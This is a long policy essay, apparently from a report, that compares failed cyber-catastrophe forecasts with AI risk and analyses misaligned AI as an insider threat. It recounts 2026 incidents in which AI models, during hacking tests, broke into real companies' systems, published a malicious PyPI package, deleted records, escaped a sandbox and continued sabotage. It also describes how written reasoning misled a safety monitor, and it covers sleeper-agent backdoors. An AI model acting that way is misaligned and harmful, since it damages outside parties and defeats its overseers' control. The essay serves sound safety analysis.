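The words people use for such incidents can affect whom they blame. The Deutsche Welle headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) makes the model sound like the culprit. In a statement quoted in the article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the event as "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

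Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks AI companies benefit from seeming helpless. In *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026), she argues that people made the decisions that led to the attack on Hugging Face. People reduced the models' safeguards, designed the test environment, and provided the tool the agents used to reach the internet. She says others could have reviewed each decision and prevented the attack.

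OpenAI's later disclosures strengthen Siskind's case. Staff had decided in June not to stop the tests. After the attack, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The company's choice of test conditions therefore mattered a great deal. Siskind was a little hard on OpenAI's first statement, which did announce stricter controls, but she was right that describing an escape can distract from the people who built the system meant to contain the models.

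The opposing view is that naming the company doesn't explain why its system acted as it did. The best evidence is that agents in the same tests behaved differently. Some read the messages about attacking Hugging Face and declined to take part, and one wrote that the agents should not be hacking infrastructure. OpenAI's staff had made the same decisions about the test for all of them, so those decisions can't fully explain why only some joined. Replacing the managers might make the tests safer, but it wouldn't change the model's behavior.

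Both views can be correct because they answer different questions. If a dog bites a neighbor, its owner may have to pay the medical bill, but that doesn't explain why the dog bit. Rid and Buchanan could treat "who" and "why" as parts of the same strategic problem because the officials who order a spying operation usually have the motive for it. In the Hugging Face case, the answer to "who" was OpenAI, but nothing OpenAI wanted from Hugging Face could explain why it happened.

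Efforts to find out what caused an incident and who is responsible for it can interfere with each other. A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to keep its logs from outside researchers. It may prefer a long inquiry into its model's behavior to questions about who allowed the tests to continue. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. A legal duty to preserve the logs and give investigators access would make those investigations easier, and a court deciding who should pay would need the same logs.

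## Failed forecasts of cyber catastrophe and doubts about AI catastrophe

Headlines about rogue AI sound familiar to cyber specialists, who have heard officials predict digital disaster since the 1990s. Those disasters have not happened, and some specialists conclude that warnings about AI are therefore less credible.

### Warnings from 1993 to 2012

Histories of cyber alarm often start with *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, a 1993 essay that wasn't very alarmed. Two RAND analysts, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, wrote it about how armies fight. They used "cyberwar" to mean fighting that relies on knowing more than the enemy does. Their model was the Mongol army, whose riders carried news between commanders hundreds of miles apart, and they thought cyberwar might be to the twenty-first century what blitzkrieg was to the twentieth. Writers who cite the essay as an early prediction that hackers would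 wreck a country are relying mostly on its title.

Predictions of that kind spread later in the 1990s, when American politicians, companies and journalists warned of "electronic Pearl Harbors", according to Hansen and Nissenbaum's *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). Leon Panetta gave the best-known version in October 2012, in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, the speech in which he also described Shamoon. He said that attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water in major cities and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Several such attacks at once, together with a physical attack, could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor", he said.

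The most destructive attack on a company that Panetta could point to was Shamoon. Replacing thousands of computers is expensive, but much less serious than a derailed train. Panetta may have been sincere, but he also wanted Congress to pass a stalled cybersecurity bill, which gave him a reason to choose vivid examples. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) recalls, in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020), that another forecaster, who had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor in a 1990s report, later explained when asked that he had hoped to scare people into action.

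By the time Panetta spoke, Thomas Rid had already argued that cyber war had never happened and was unlikely to happen. Rid, who later wrote about attribution with Buchanan, held that an act of war has to be potentially lethal, a means to an end, and political, and that no cyberattack had met all three criteria. Stone, in *Cyber War Will Take Place*, disputed the way Rid connected force, violence and lethality. Much of this disagreement is about the word "war". Rid's thesis would still hold if a cyberattack cost hundreds of billions of dollars without killing anyone.

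### What WannaCry and NotPetya showed

The two large attacks of 2017 came closer to the forecasts than anything before them. On May 12, WannaCry began locking computers and demanding $300 in bitcoin to release the files. It reached more than 200,000 systems in some 150 countries before a researcher found a kill switch that stopped it, and British hospitals canceled surgery. NotPetya followed within weeks, and the US government called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. The shipping company Maersk reported $200 million to $300 million in lost revenue and cleanup costs, according to Robert Knake of the Council on Foreign Relations.

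Tom Johansmeyer, who studies the economics of cyberattacks, thinks that description badly misled people. His *Rewriting History* (2026) estimates the losses from 24 major cyber events since 1998. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, or $11.9 billion in 2023 dollars, which he finds is well below the average for such events. Together, the 24 events cost about $350 billion after inflation, whereas natural disasters cost $635.8 billion in 2024 alone, according to Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026). Only two events, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, cost more than 0.3 percent of US economic output. Both were worms, malicious code that spreads from computer to computer by itself.

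These figures are rough. Estimates for WannaCry run from $4 billion to the $8 billion cited in Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, and none of them assigns a monetary value to canceled operations. Global averages also don't show which countries suffered most. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts the damage in Ukraine at about $560 million, or up to 0.5 percent of the country's output. NotPetya may have been as serious for Ukraine as the worst worms were for the United States.

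The attacks of 2017 showed that malicious code could spread around the world in hours and shut hospitals its creators may not have had in mind, but they did not cause the mass casualties or social collapse that Panetta's listeners might have expected. The rest of Johansmeyer's list also fits the forecasts poorly. Panetta worried about hostile states and extremist groups, but most of the damage came from worms that no government had released, and Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts the cost of state attacks at only $40 billion over 26 years.

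### Threat inflation and securitization

One term critics use for these warnings is threat inflation, an attempt by influential people to make others more worried about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb*, Brito and Watkins (2011) took the term from earlier work on American foreign policy and compared the cyber debate to the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

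Their comparison includes the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", which covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and so let officials combine the likelihood of a chemical weapon with the destructiveness of a nuclear one. They found the claim that outsiders probed Pentagon computers hundreds of thousands of times a day similarly loose. A probe is like trying a doorknob to see whether it is locked, so the count is weak evidence of break-ins. They also warned that companies selling security to the government would profit from alarm. Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* was among the critical responses at the time.

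The term "AI risk" can mislead in the same way as "weapons of mass destruction". It covers both fraudulent emails, which are common, and human extinction, which is speculative, so a careless speaker can use evidence of fraudulent emails to support claims about extinction.

Securitization means taking an issue out of ordinary political debate by presenting it as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers. A government can securitize a real danger, so the term, unlike "threat inflation," doesn't imply that anyone has exaggerated.

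Hansen and Nissenbaum thought cyber security had an extreme form of securitization, which they called hypersecuritization. In its scenarios, damage to a network leads almost at once to financial, social and military breakdown. Nuclear strategists could refer to Hiroshima, but the cyber scenarios had no precedent. They could therefore be called exaggerated, but nobody could prove that they wouldn't happen, and the stakes made them hard to ignore. Warnings about AI catastrophe are in much the same position.

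False alarms can also direct attention to the wrong threat. *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a 2019 article by Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, traces the phrase over 25 years and finds that officials did the most to spread it, often without evidence. Many people have since argued that watching for an attack on infrastructure left the United States unprepared for Russia's interference in the 2016 election.

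### The argument for discounting AI warnings

The inference from cyber to AI goes like this:

1. For decades, prominent people forecast a digital catastrophe, and it did not come.
2. Warnings about AI resemble those forecasts.
3. A warning that resembles many failed ones deserves less belief.
4. Warnings of AI catastrophe therefore deserve a discount.

Johansmeyer made this argument early and clearly in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. Writing shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model, he argued that fear of AI, like fear of cyber war before it, had grown faster than the evidence. He took the frequent use of words like "could" and "may" in writing about AI as a sign that the writers had little experience to draw on. He worried that governments would adopt deterrence policies too early and cause the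 escalation they feared. He also thought that AI was unlikely to change the balance much, and that fear of extinction distracted from real threats.

Some of this skepticism has dated quickly. Within a year Anthropic had reported the Claude Code espionage campaign, and Mythos's discoveries followed in 2026. Those events don't make extinction more likely by themselves, but critics can no longer say that AI's effect on hacking is all conjecture.

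In June 2026, a second RUSI commentary, Louise Marie Hurel's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, accepted that frontier AI deserves some attention as a security matter but objected to how governments decide who may use it. An executive order that month had asked developers to let the US government examine certain models before anyone else, but the threshold for choosing the models was classified. Ten days later, a directive cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hurel contrasts this with the European Union, whose powers to inspect models are set out in a published law. She wants shared, public criteria for access, and warns that attention to the most advanced models may draw effort away from basic defenses against phishing and stolen passwords.

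Hurel's version of the argument is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the danger being small. Even if Mythos is as capable as Anthropic says, there is a good case for letting people see the rules for who gets access to it.

### How much a false alarm proves

Supporters of discounting warnings after repeated false alarms tend to overlook that the discount can only cancel a warning's effect. Suppose someone initially gives a disaster a 2 percent chance of happening, and experts would sound an alarm 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. Hearing the alarm should raise the estimate to about 16 percent. If the listener then learns that these experts sound the alarm 90 percent of the time whether or not there is any danger, the alarm is worthless as evidence and the estimate should return to 2 percent, not fall to zero. A long record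 of false alarms is therefore a reason to ignore the people raising them and look at the other evidence.

Lewis counted 25 years without a catastrophic cyberattack. That record is evidence too, but it is weaker than it seems. If the chance of such an attack had been 5 percent each year, there would still have been a 28 percent chance of seeing none. The calculation also only helps with the future if conditions stay the same, and people disagree about whether they will with AI.

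The track record also depends on which forecasts are counted. The 1991 report *Computers at Risk* warned of patient, well-funded intruders who would exploit a break-in for as long as they could, which is a good description of the state hackers of the following decades. Security specialists also expected AI to find flaws faster than people could patch them, and it now does. Forecasts of what attackers would be able to do have held up fairly well. The forecasts that failed were mostly that someone would use those abilities to cause mass destruction, so it makes more sense to discount forecasts of that kind.

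The resemblance in the second premise is also looser than it looks. Johansmeyer describes the Center for AI Safety as calling the potential misuse of AI a risk of extinction. The center's well-known statement on extinction doesn't mention misuse, and many who signed it were worried about losing control of AI systems. If that worry is treated as one about attackers, the history of cyberattacks naturally seems like the right comparison.

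### Why the catastrophe did not come

Lewis attributes the failed forecasts to scarce skills, attackers' restraint and the ability of modern economies to recover. His explanation is more useful than the record alone because analysts can check whether each part still holds.

A catastrophic attack takes planning, reconnaissance and purpose-built tools, and it may have to hit many targets at once. Poisoning a country's water, for example, would mean breaking into a great many separate city systems. Lewis complained in 2020 that people had predicted every year for over a decade that terrorists and criminals would have the necessary skills in two or three years. Capable AI agents weaken this skills barrier more than the other barriers, because they ease the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer described. Better code can't remove physical obstacles, however. Lewis points out that poisoning a large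 river would take more chemicals than most companies keep on hand.

Attackers held back for several reasons. China and Russia could have done serious damage to the United States, but they expected massive retaliation and had little to gain. Skilled criminals wanted money, and destroying a power station earns little. AI doesn't give the Chinese government a new reason to start a war, but it could give destructive abilities to small groups that want the destruction for its own sake, and whose members don't expect to survive or be caught. It could also make retaliation less likely by making attacks harder to attribute. This matters because Lewis thought attackers held back partly because they weren't sure they could stay hidden.

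There is good evidence that societies recover from attacks and infrastructure failures. Before the Second World War, planners assumed that bombing would break civilian morale and cripple production, but people repaired the damage and production resumed. Johansmeyer's *Lights Out* (2025) compares several blackouts and finds that those caused by cyberattacks have been milder and easier to fix than people feared, without significant unrest. Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* uses disaster research to argue that infrastructure failures don't cause society to collapse.

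Agents could speed up recovery, for instance by rebuilding damaged systems, but they could also keep attacking during the repairs. Engineers restored Ukraine's power within hours in 2015. Their work would have been harder if an agent had been looking for another way into the same network, and harder still if 50 other cities under similar attack had needed the same few specialists. The cases Johansmeyer studied don't show how people would cope with that.

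### The age of worms

Jason Healey expects AI to bring back conditions that cyber specialists of his generation remember. In January 2003 he was working at an investment bank when a worm called SQL Slammer struck. It scanned more than 90 percent of the internet in under ten minutes. It carried no malicious payload, but the flood of traffic crippled networks, and the bank disconnected from the internet for a week while staff patched its systems.

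*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, July 2026) argues that attackers in those years needed little deception because nearly every computer had the same flaws. That changed when Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for two months to retrain 8,500 employees in writing secure software, and when companies built better defenses. AI is now finding tens of thousands of flaws. Healey writes that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed use by attackers has fallen from about ten months five years ago to three hours, while organizations take 243 days on average to install a patch.

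He thinks AI may eventually give defenders the advantage, but only after "years of hell". Hospital equipment, factory controls and home routers may remain outside the protection of the big AI companies. He expects elite espionage to stay difficult because an agent that breaks in easily may still have trouble hiding for months in a well-defended network.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published a month earlier, takes a more hopeful view of the same history. It treats the attacks of 2017 as crises from which governments learned to share information and respond together, and says that fear of an inevitable global catastrophe has become less common. But it warns that most decision-makers don't have the data or tools to prepare for a crisis involving AI, because only a few governments and companies have access to the most capable models.

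The two accounts are compatible if the crises are survivable. Healey also thinks disasters led to better security, and he compares the coming period to a forest fire that clears out old software. The accounts differ mainly over how long the learning takes and how much it costs. Healey puts the damage from worms between 1999 and 2004 at more than $250 billion, roughly $40 billion a year. He takes the figure from Johansmeyer, who uses the same history to argue for calm. A repeat would probably cost more, since hospitals and utilities depend on computers far more than they did then, but the damage would be much closer to that of several bad hurricane seasons than to the end of civilization.

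Healey's forecast is easier to judge than Panetta's because it describes something that has already happened once, and people will be able to see within a few years whether losses are rising toward the old level. But it is about criminals and governments using AI, so even if it comes true, it won't settle whether anyone will lose control of an AI system.

### Restraint and systems without motives

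Lewis's evidence of restraint comes from watching governments and criminals for more than two decades, and it is about what they wanted and feared. It also applies to their AI agents as long as the agents follow orders, because a Russian general who doesn't want to black out Chicago won't order an agent to do it.

Twenty-five years of Russian caution in cyberspace are not evidence of how an AI agent with a different objective would behave. Suppose an agent is told to finish a large calculation and takes over thousands of computers to get more processing power, including several that run a hospital's scanners. A criminal gang might leave the hospital alone to avoid attracting the police, but the agent would do so only if its training had taught it to care about hospitals or somebody had blocked its access.

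This doesn't show that such an agent is likely to exist. Most software that can't be deterred by retaliation also has no goal of harming anyone. Without the evidence of restraint, the question remains open, and answering it requires studying AI systems themselves, including tests in which models have acted against instructions.

Worms are the closest thing in cyber history to a system with no motives. Slammer could not be deterred, and worms account for most of the recorded losses from major cyber events. Hansen and Nissenbaum note that computer scientists had recognized by the mid-1990s that unpredictable systems could be dangerous without an attacker. Warnings like Panetta's, however, were about enemies. The worms were eventually stopped because they were simple. Each relied on particular flaws or tricks and couldn't look for new ones after people had patched their computers or learned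 to recognize the tricks. WannaCry also could not remove its own kill switch, whereas a capable agent might be able to remove one and find new flaws to exploit.

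## AI systems with goals of their own

A worm's purpose comes from its author, and an investigator who finds the author can usually learn what that purpose was. Training, by contrast, can give an AI system goals that nobody chose. The most serious criticism of the concepts borrowed from cyber policy is that they cannot account for such a system.

### The charge against the cyber concepts

The charge runs as follows:

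1. Cyber concepts direct analysts to look for a hostile person or government behind the code.
2. A misaligned system has no such person behind it.
3. Analysts who rely on these concepts will therefore overlook a misaligned system, or treat what it does as misuse by somebody they haven't found yet.

The first premise is true of attribution, deterrence and tacit bargaining, but less true of everyday defense, which can block an intrusion regardless of motive.

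The second premise is right about hostility, but people trained the system, deployed it and chose its permissions, and they may be to blame for the result.

The conclusion is harder to defend because it is a prediction about people. A doctor who specializes in infections may test for one first but can still recognize a poisoning when the tests come back negative. Cyber specialists might also look for an attacker first and then change their minds. Finding out whether they do, and how long it takes, requires evidence about what they have written and done.

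The charge also leaves out another possible mistake. An analyst who finds no attacker may decide that the incident was an accident, repair the faulty equipment and never examine the system's objectives. Anthropic nearly made this mistake in July 2026.

### What "goals of its own" means

An AI system has a goal, as the term is used here, if it keeps taking steps toward some outcome when circumstances change and tries another approach when one fails. The system doesn't have to be conscious or want anything. The goal is the system's own if neither its developers nor its users intended it.

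*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a simple example. Researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. The goals "get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behavior in training, so both earned the same reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

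Sometimes the reward is at fault. In another experiment, people watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people watching.

Moving the coin was enough to show which goal the first agent had learned. This method is harder to use on a large language model, which may recognize that it is being tested. CNAS reports that in some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness.

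Such goals can be quite modest. A manager who asks an agent to finish a sales report by Friday assumes it won't log in with a colleague's password to get the missing figures. If it does, its goal is to finish the report by any available means, which is not what the manager intended. The best-documented incidents of 2026 were more like this than like a secret plan.

### A worm, a sabotaged agent and a misaligned agent

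Imagine that a hospital's administrators find a program copying itself onto computers where it doesn't belong and slowing them down.

The Morris worm spread across the early internet in November 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had written it to spread quietly. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to set their computers to answer "yes" falsely, so he had the worm install another copy one time in seven anyway. That was far too often, and copies piled up until they stalled perhaps a tenth of the computers then connected to the internet. Morris hadn't intended this, but the worm did what his code specified. Programmers at several universities took it apart and closed the security holes it used.

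Now suppose the program is an AI agent the hospital uses to keep its scheduling software running. A foreign intelligence service has tampered with the agent's training data so that it works normally until a certain phrase appears in an appointment note, then starts copying itself. The service is an enemy with a purpose. Investigators who discover the phrase can warn other hospitals about it and may be able to work out who planted it.

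The same agent could also start copying itself even if nobody had tampered with it. Its developer rewarded it in training for keeping the software available, and spare copies meant fewer interruptions. The developer's test network always had idle machines, so the copying did no harm there and nobody noticed it. In the hospital, the agent copies itself onto the radiology department's machines because those have spare capacity. Investigators looking for an attacker's work could search the training data for months and find nothing wrong.

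CNAS finds that a sabotaged model may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools can detect and limit both. In the first hour, the hospital's staff would respond to all these cases, including the worm, in roughly the same way. They would disconnect the affected machines, stop the program and get radiology working again.

The causes matter more when the hospital decides what to do next. Protecting the training data from intruders would prevent the sabotage but not the misalignment, which needs no adversary. CNAS also warns that misalignment may get worse as systems improve. An agent that made copies by mistake might stop after an upgrade, but one that had learned to make copies might get better at finding places to put them. The second agent might also resist correction, so its errors could accumulate, unlike random mistakes.

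The boundary between sabotage and misalignment is less clear in research than in the hospital. Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The experiment was about sabotage, but CNAS uses it as evidence that misalignment can also be hard to remove. The inference is reasonable, though a goal a model picks up by accident might be less durable than one researchers planted on purpose.

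### Insider threat, assumed breach and zero trust

Cyber specialists can answer the charge well, because their field long ago stopped assuming that danger comes from outside. An insider threat comes from someone who already has legitimate access. Assumed breach means planning defenses as though an intruder has already got in. Under zero trust, no user, device or program gets access just because it is inside the network, and the system checks each request against the requester's identity and permissions.

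The official definition of insider threat covers more than spying. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) quotes a US government task force that described it in 2012 as harm an insider does through authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly". An insider therefore needs access and has to do damage, but doesn't need to be malicious. One of the paper's examples is Terry Childs, an engineer who ran San Francisco's fiber-optic network and, without a foreign government behind him, denied the city administrative control over parts of it.

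Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models now meet both parts of the definition. More than 1.3 million people have used the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, and staff use it to build agents that can work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. In experiments, models have leaked information, tried blackmail, sabotaged work and attempted to copy themselves. The researchers acknowledge that a model's behavior in an artificial test doesn't show what it will do in an office, but they still call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk human insiders pose.

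They also found that most official frameworks refer to an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so a program that monitors employees may not cover an AI agent with the same access. This supports part of the charge. The concept was broad enough for AI, but most of the people who wrote the frameworks had only humans in mind.

Assumed breach and zero trust don't have this problem, since they already apply to software and don't depend on motive. If the hospital used zero trust properly, its scheduling agent could copy itself to a radiology computer only if somebody had given it permission to install programs there. This restriction would contain the damage equally well whether the agent was sabotaged or misaligned.

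Zero trust checks whether a request has permission, not whether it serves a good purpose. An agent allowed to read patients' records and send email can leak the records without exceeding its permissions. Tighter permissions would help but would make the agent less useful. CNAS expects pressure to loosen such limits as AI improves, because a planning system is more useful when connected to command systems and a hacking system works best with internet access.

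### Where an AI system differs from a disloyal employee

Unlike employees, an organization's AI systems may be thousands of copies of one model, which all share its flaws. Suppose that each of an agency's 10,000 employees independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous. The agency should expect about ten dangerous employees. If it instead runs 10,000 copies of a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a dangerous flaw, the expected number of flawed copies is still ten, but there is a 99.9 percent chance that no copy has the flaw and a 0.1 percent chance that all of them do.

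This undermines a standard precaution, having two people approve anything dangerous. The chance that two independent employees are both dangerous is one in a million, but for two copies of the same model it is still one in 1,000. The second approval therefore adds almost nothing against a flaw the copies share. CNAS warns that relying on a single model family could, for this reason, create a single point of failure, and suggests that agencies doing sensitive work consider buying from at least two independent developers.

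An AI agent's motives are also hard to investigate. Investigators who suspect an employee can look for debts, foreign contacts, a grievance or a change in political beliefs. An AI agent has no bank account, and investigators may learn little about what it will do from an ideology it expresses. Its closest equivalent to a personal history is its training record, which its developer usually keeps secret. CNAS wants cryptographic methods that would let developers prove claims about this record without revealing all of it.

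Many AI systems write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act, and this can sometimes reveal what they are doing. But CNAS warns against simply punishing suspicious reasoning in training, because the model may learn to leave it out and continue the behavior. A government buyer that rejected any model with worrying reasoning could encourage developers to train models this way.

An organization may also use the same AI system for work and for security. If the hospital's network monitor were another copy of the scheduling agent, it might treat the copying as normal. AI developers face a more serious version of this problem, because a model can have a degree of influence over its successor that few human insiders have had over theirs. Developers use models to write training code, generate training data and help evaluate new models, so a misaligned model could pass on its tendencies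 and then help decide whether its successor was safe.

### Four break-ins during hacking tests

Much of this discussion was theoretical until the summer of 2026. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

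Each incident began with a capture-the-flag exercise, a test in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic ran the tests without the usual safeguards against hacking. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

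In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found credentials that let it reach the internet and decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an account, so it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and briefly looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, until it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malicious code. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

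Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and searched for it. The model concluded that the internet was an elaborate replica, broke into a neighboring system, and stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

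In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, and the company took this as evidence of what they believed. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. An AI company with access to all the logs had mistaken misalignment for an accident. Critics of cyber concepts would have expected a different mistake, in which investigators looked for a hacker and failed to find one.

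### Recklessness without concealment

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness is a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

To test for biased reasoning, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in its reasoning for about 1 percent of its actions. It once wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would not be okay, then concluded a moment later that the internet was probably simulated.

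To test for recklessness, the researchers replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, and edited what it saw. When they strengthened the evidence that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. With or without the stronger evidence, it kept acting outside the test environment in about 45 percent of replays. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet kept it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 percent of replays.

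Reminders also wore off quickly. When the researchers told the model to stay within its assigned task, it stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time if it had taken three more turns since then. A human employee who forgot an instruction this quickly would seem careless rather than disloyal, and the official definition of insider threat includes carelessness.

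Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This weakens any comparison with a spy. Some evidence hinted that Mythos 5's statements did not fully match what was going on inside it. For example, 27 percent of its answers acknowledged possible harm when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Anthropic considers this evidence weak, which seems right because small changes in wording also altered the answers.

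Biased reasoning could still defeat a monitor without any attempt at concealment. Anthropic tested a monitor, based on another Claude model, that checks transcripts afterward for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had not read the reasoning judged the evidence fairly well. A monitor's independence therefore seems to depend on what it reads as well as on who made it.

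The research model's case suggests that giving a model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty is a fairly easy precaution. The research model had stopped by itself, but it did so in only 5.5 percent of replays from the same point. When researchers gave it such a command, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its target. The precaution works well on a model that keeps going because it has no permitted way to stop, but it would do little about one with a hidden purpose.

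Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behavior, but it now thinks that one mistake probably made the model worse. It had trained two versions, one of them on tasks that included impossible ones, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The company released the other version because staff found it more usable and early evidence suggested that training on impossible tasks made the model lazy. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the situation was fake.

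Anthropic investigated itself and relied heavily on AI models to grade the results. METR, which also investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, has agreed to carry out an independent inquiry. The main findings are easier to believe because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and because its revised account is less favorable to its product than the first.

Anthropic thinks that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is good evidence for ordinary security, which would have prevented the harm even if nobody understood the models' objectives. But isolation isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took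 a series of unauthorized actions.

### Reading Mythos as a control problem

Some people with a security background had been writing about loss of control before these incidents became public. The Institute for Security and Technology, which had earlier organized the Ransomware Task Force, announced a survey on the subject in October 2025. In February 2026 it published a report that applied indications and warning, a method intelligence agencies use to watch for signs of trouble, to AI systems. In the report, Chin and colleagues list seven indicators, none of which requires an enemy: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization, and drift in a model's behavior.

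When Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, most of the attention went to its ability to find software flaws. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued that policymakers were asking too narrow a question, and should consider what a very capable model would do with a difficult goal, some freedom and imperfect restrictions, as well as what a criminal could ask it to do.

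The evidence came largely from Anthropic's own documentation. An early version of the model had escaped from a restricted environment and then posted how it did so on public websites. Another time, a user asked the model to stop one job and it shut down others too. In about 29 percent of transcripts from one set of evaluations, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model did not start sabotage on its own, but when researchers gave it a task in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage twice as often as earlier models did.

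Verma and Tkeshelashvili say that control can fail even when there is no strong evidence that a system has a coherent hidden goal. The July disclosures fit this description well. Some of Verma and Tkeshelashvili's labels are less certain. For example, they classify the extra shutdowns as goal misgeneralization, but closing too many jobs could be a simple mistake, and one incident isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic judged the overall risk from the model to be very low, though higher than for its predecessors.

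Even this article returns to the language of misuse. After describing covert sabotage by the model, the two analysts warn that it gives malicious actors an advantage, because they could plant instructions that trigger it. This is a fair concern, but the problem can arise without a hostile person. Other writers have stayed within the misuse framework throughout. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) contrasts keeping advanced models away from bad actors with repairing weak cyber infrastructure, and both are ways of dealing with attackers.

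### What national security practitioners expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people, 87 percent of whom had worked for the US government. Asked to rank the main threats from AI, 72 percent put adversarial misuse in their top three, while only 39 percent chose the gradual transfer of human decisions to AI systems.

When the survey asked the same people directly about loss of control, 87 percent of those who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. About a quarter saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Respondents split evenly over whether reliable warning signs would come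 before AI with human-level abilities in every field.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the charge, that respondents' concepts hid the problem from them, because they gave it a one-in-three chance. But the ranking suggests that respondents still think of misuse first, and a government that set its budget by such rankings would spend most of the money on defending against attackers. Many respondents also said that nobody had a procedure for acting on a warning sign.

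Only 16 percent of respondents listed cybersecurity as a main area of expertise, which limits what the survey can show about cyber specialists. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, which probably favored people already interested in AI risk. "Outside human control" could also mean anything from a brief escape during a test to a permanent takeover, so some of the disagreement may be about what the phrase means.

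The concern is more impressive because the survey closed on July 15, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili says she is sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the answers.

### Military agents that escape

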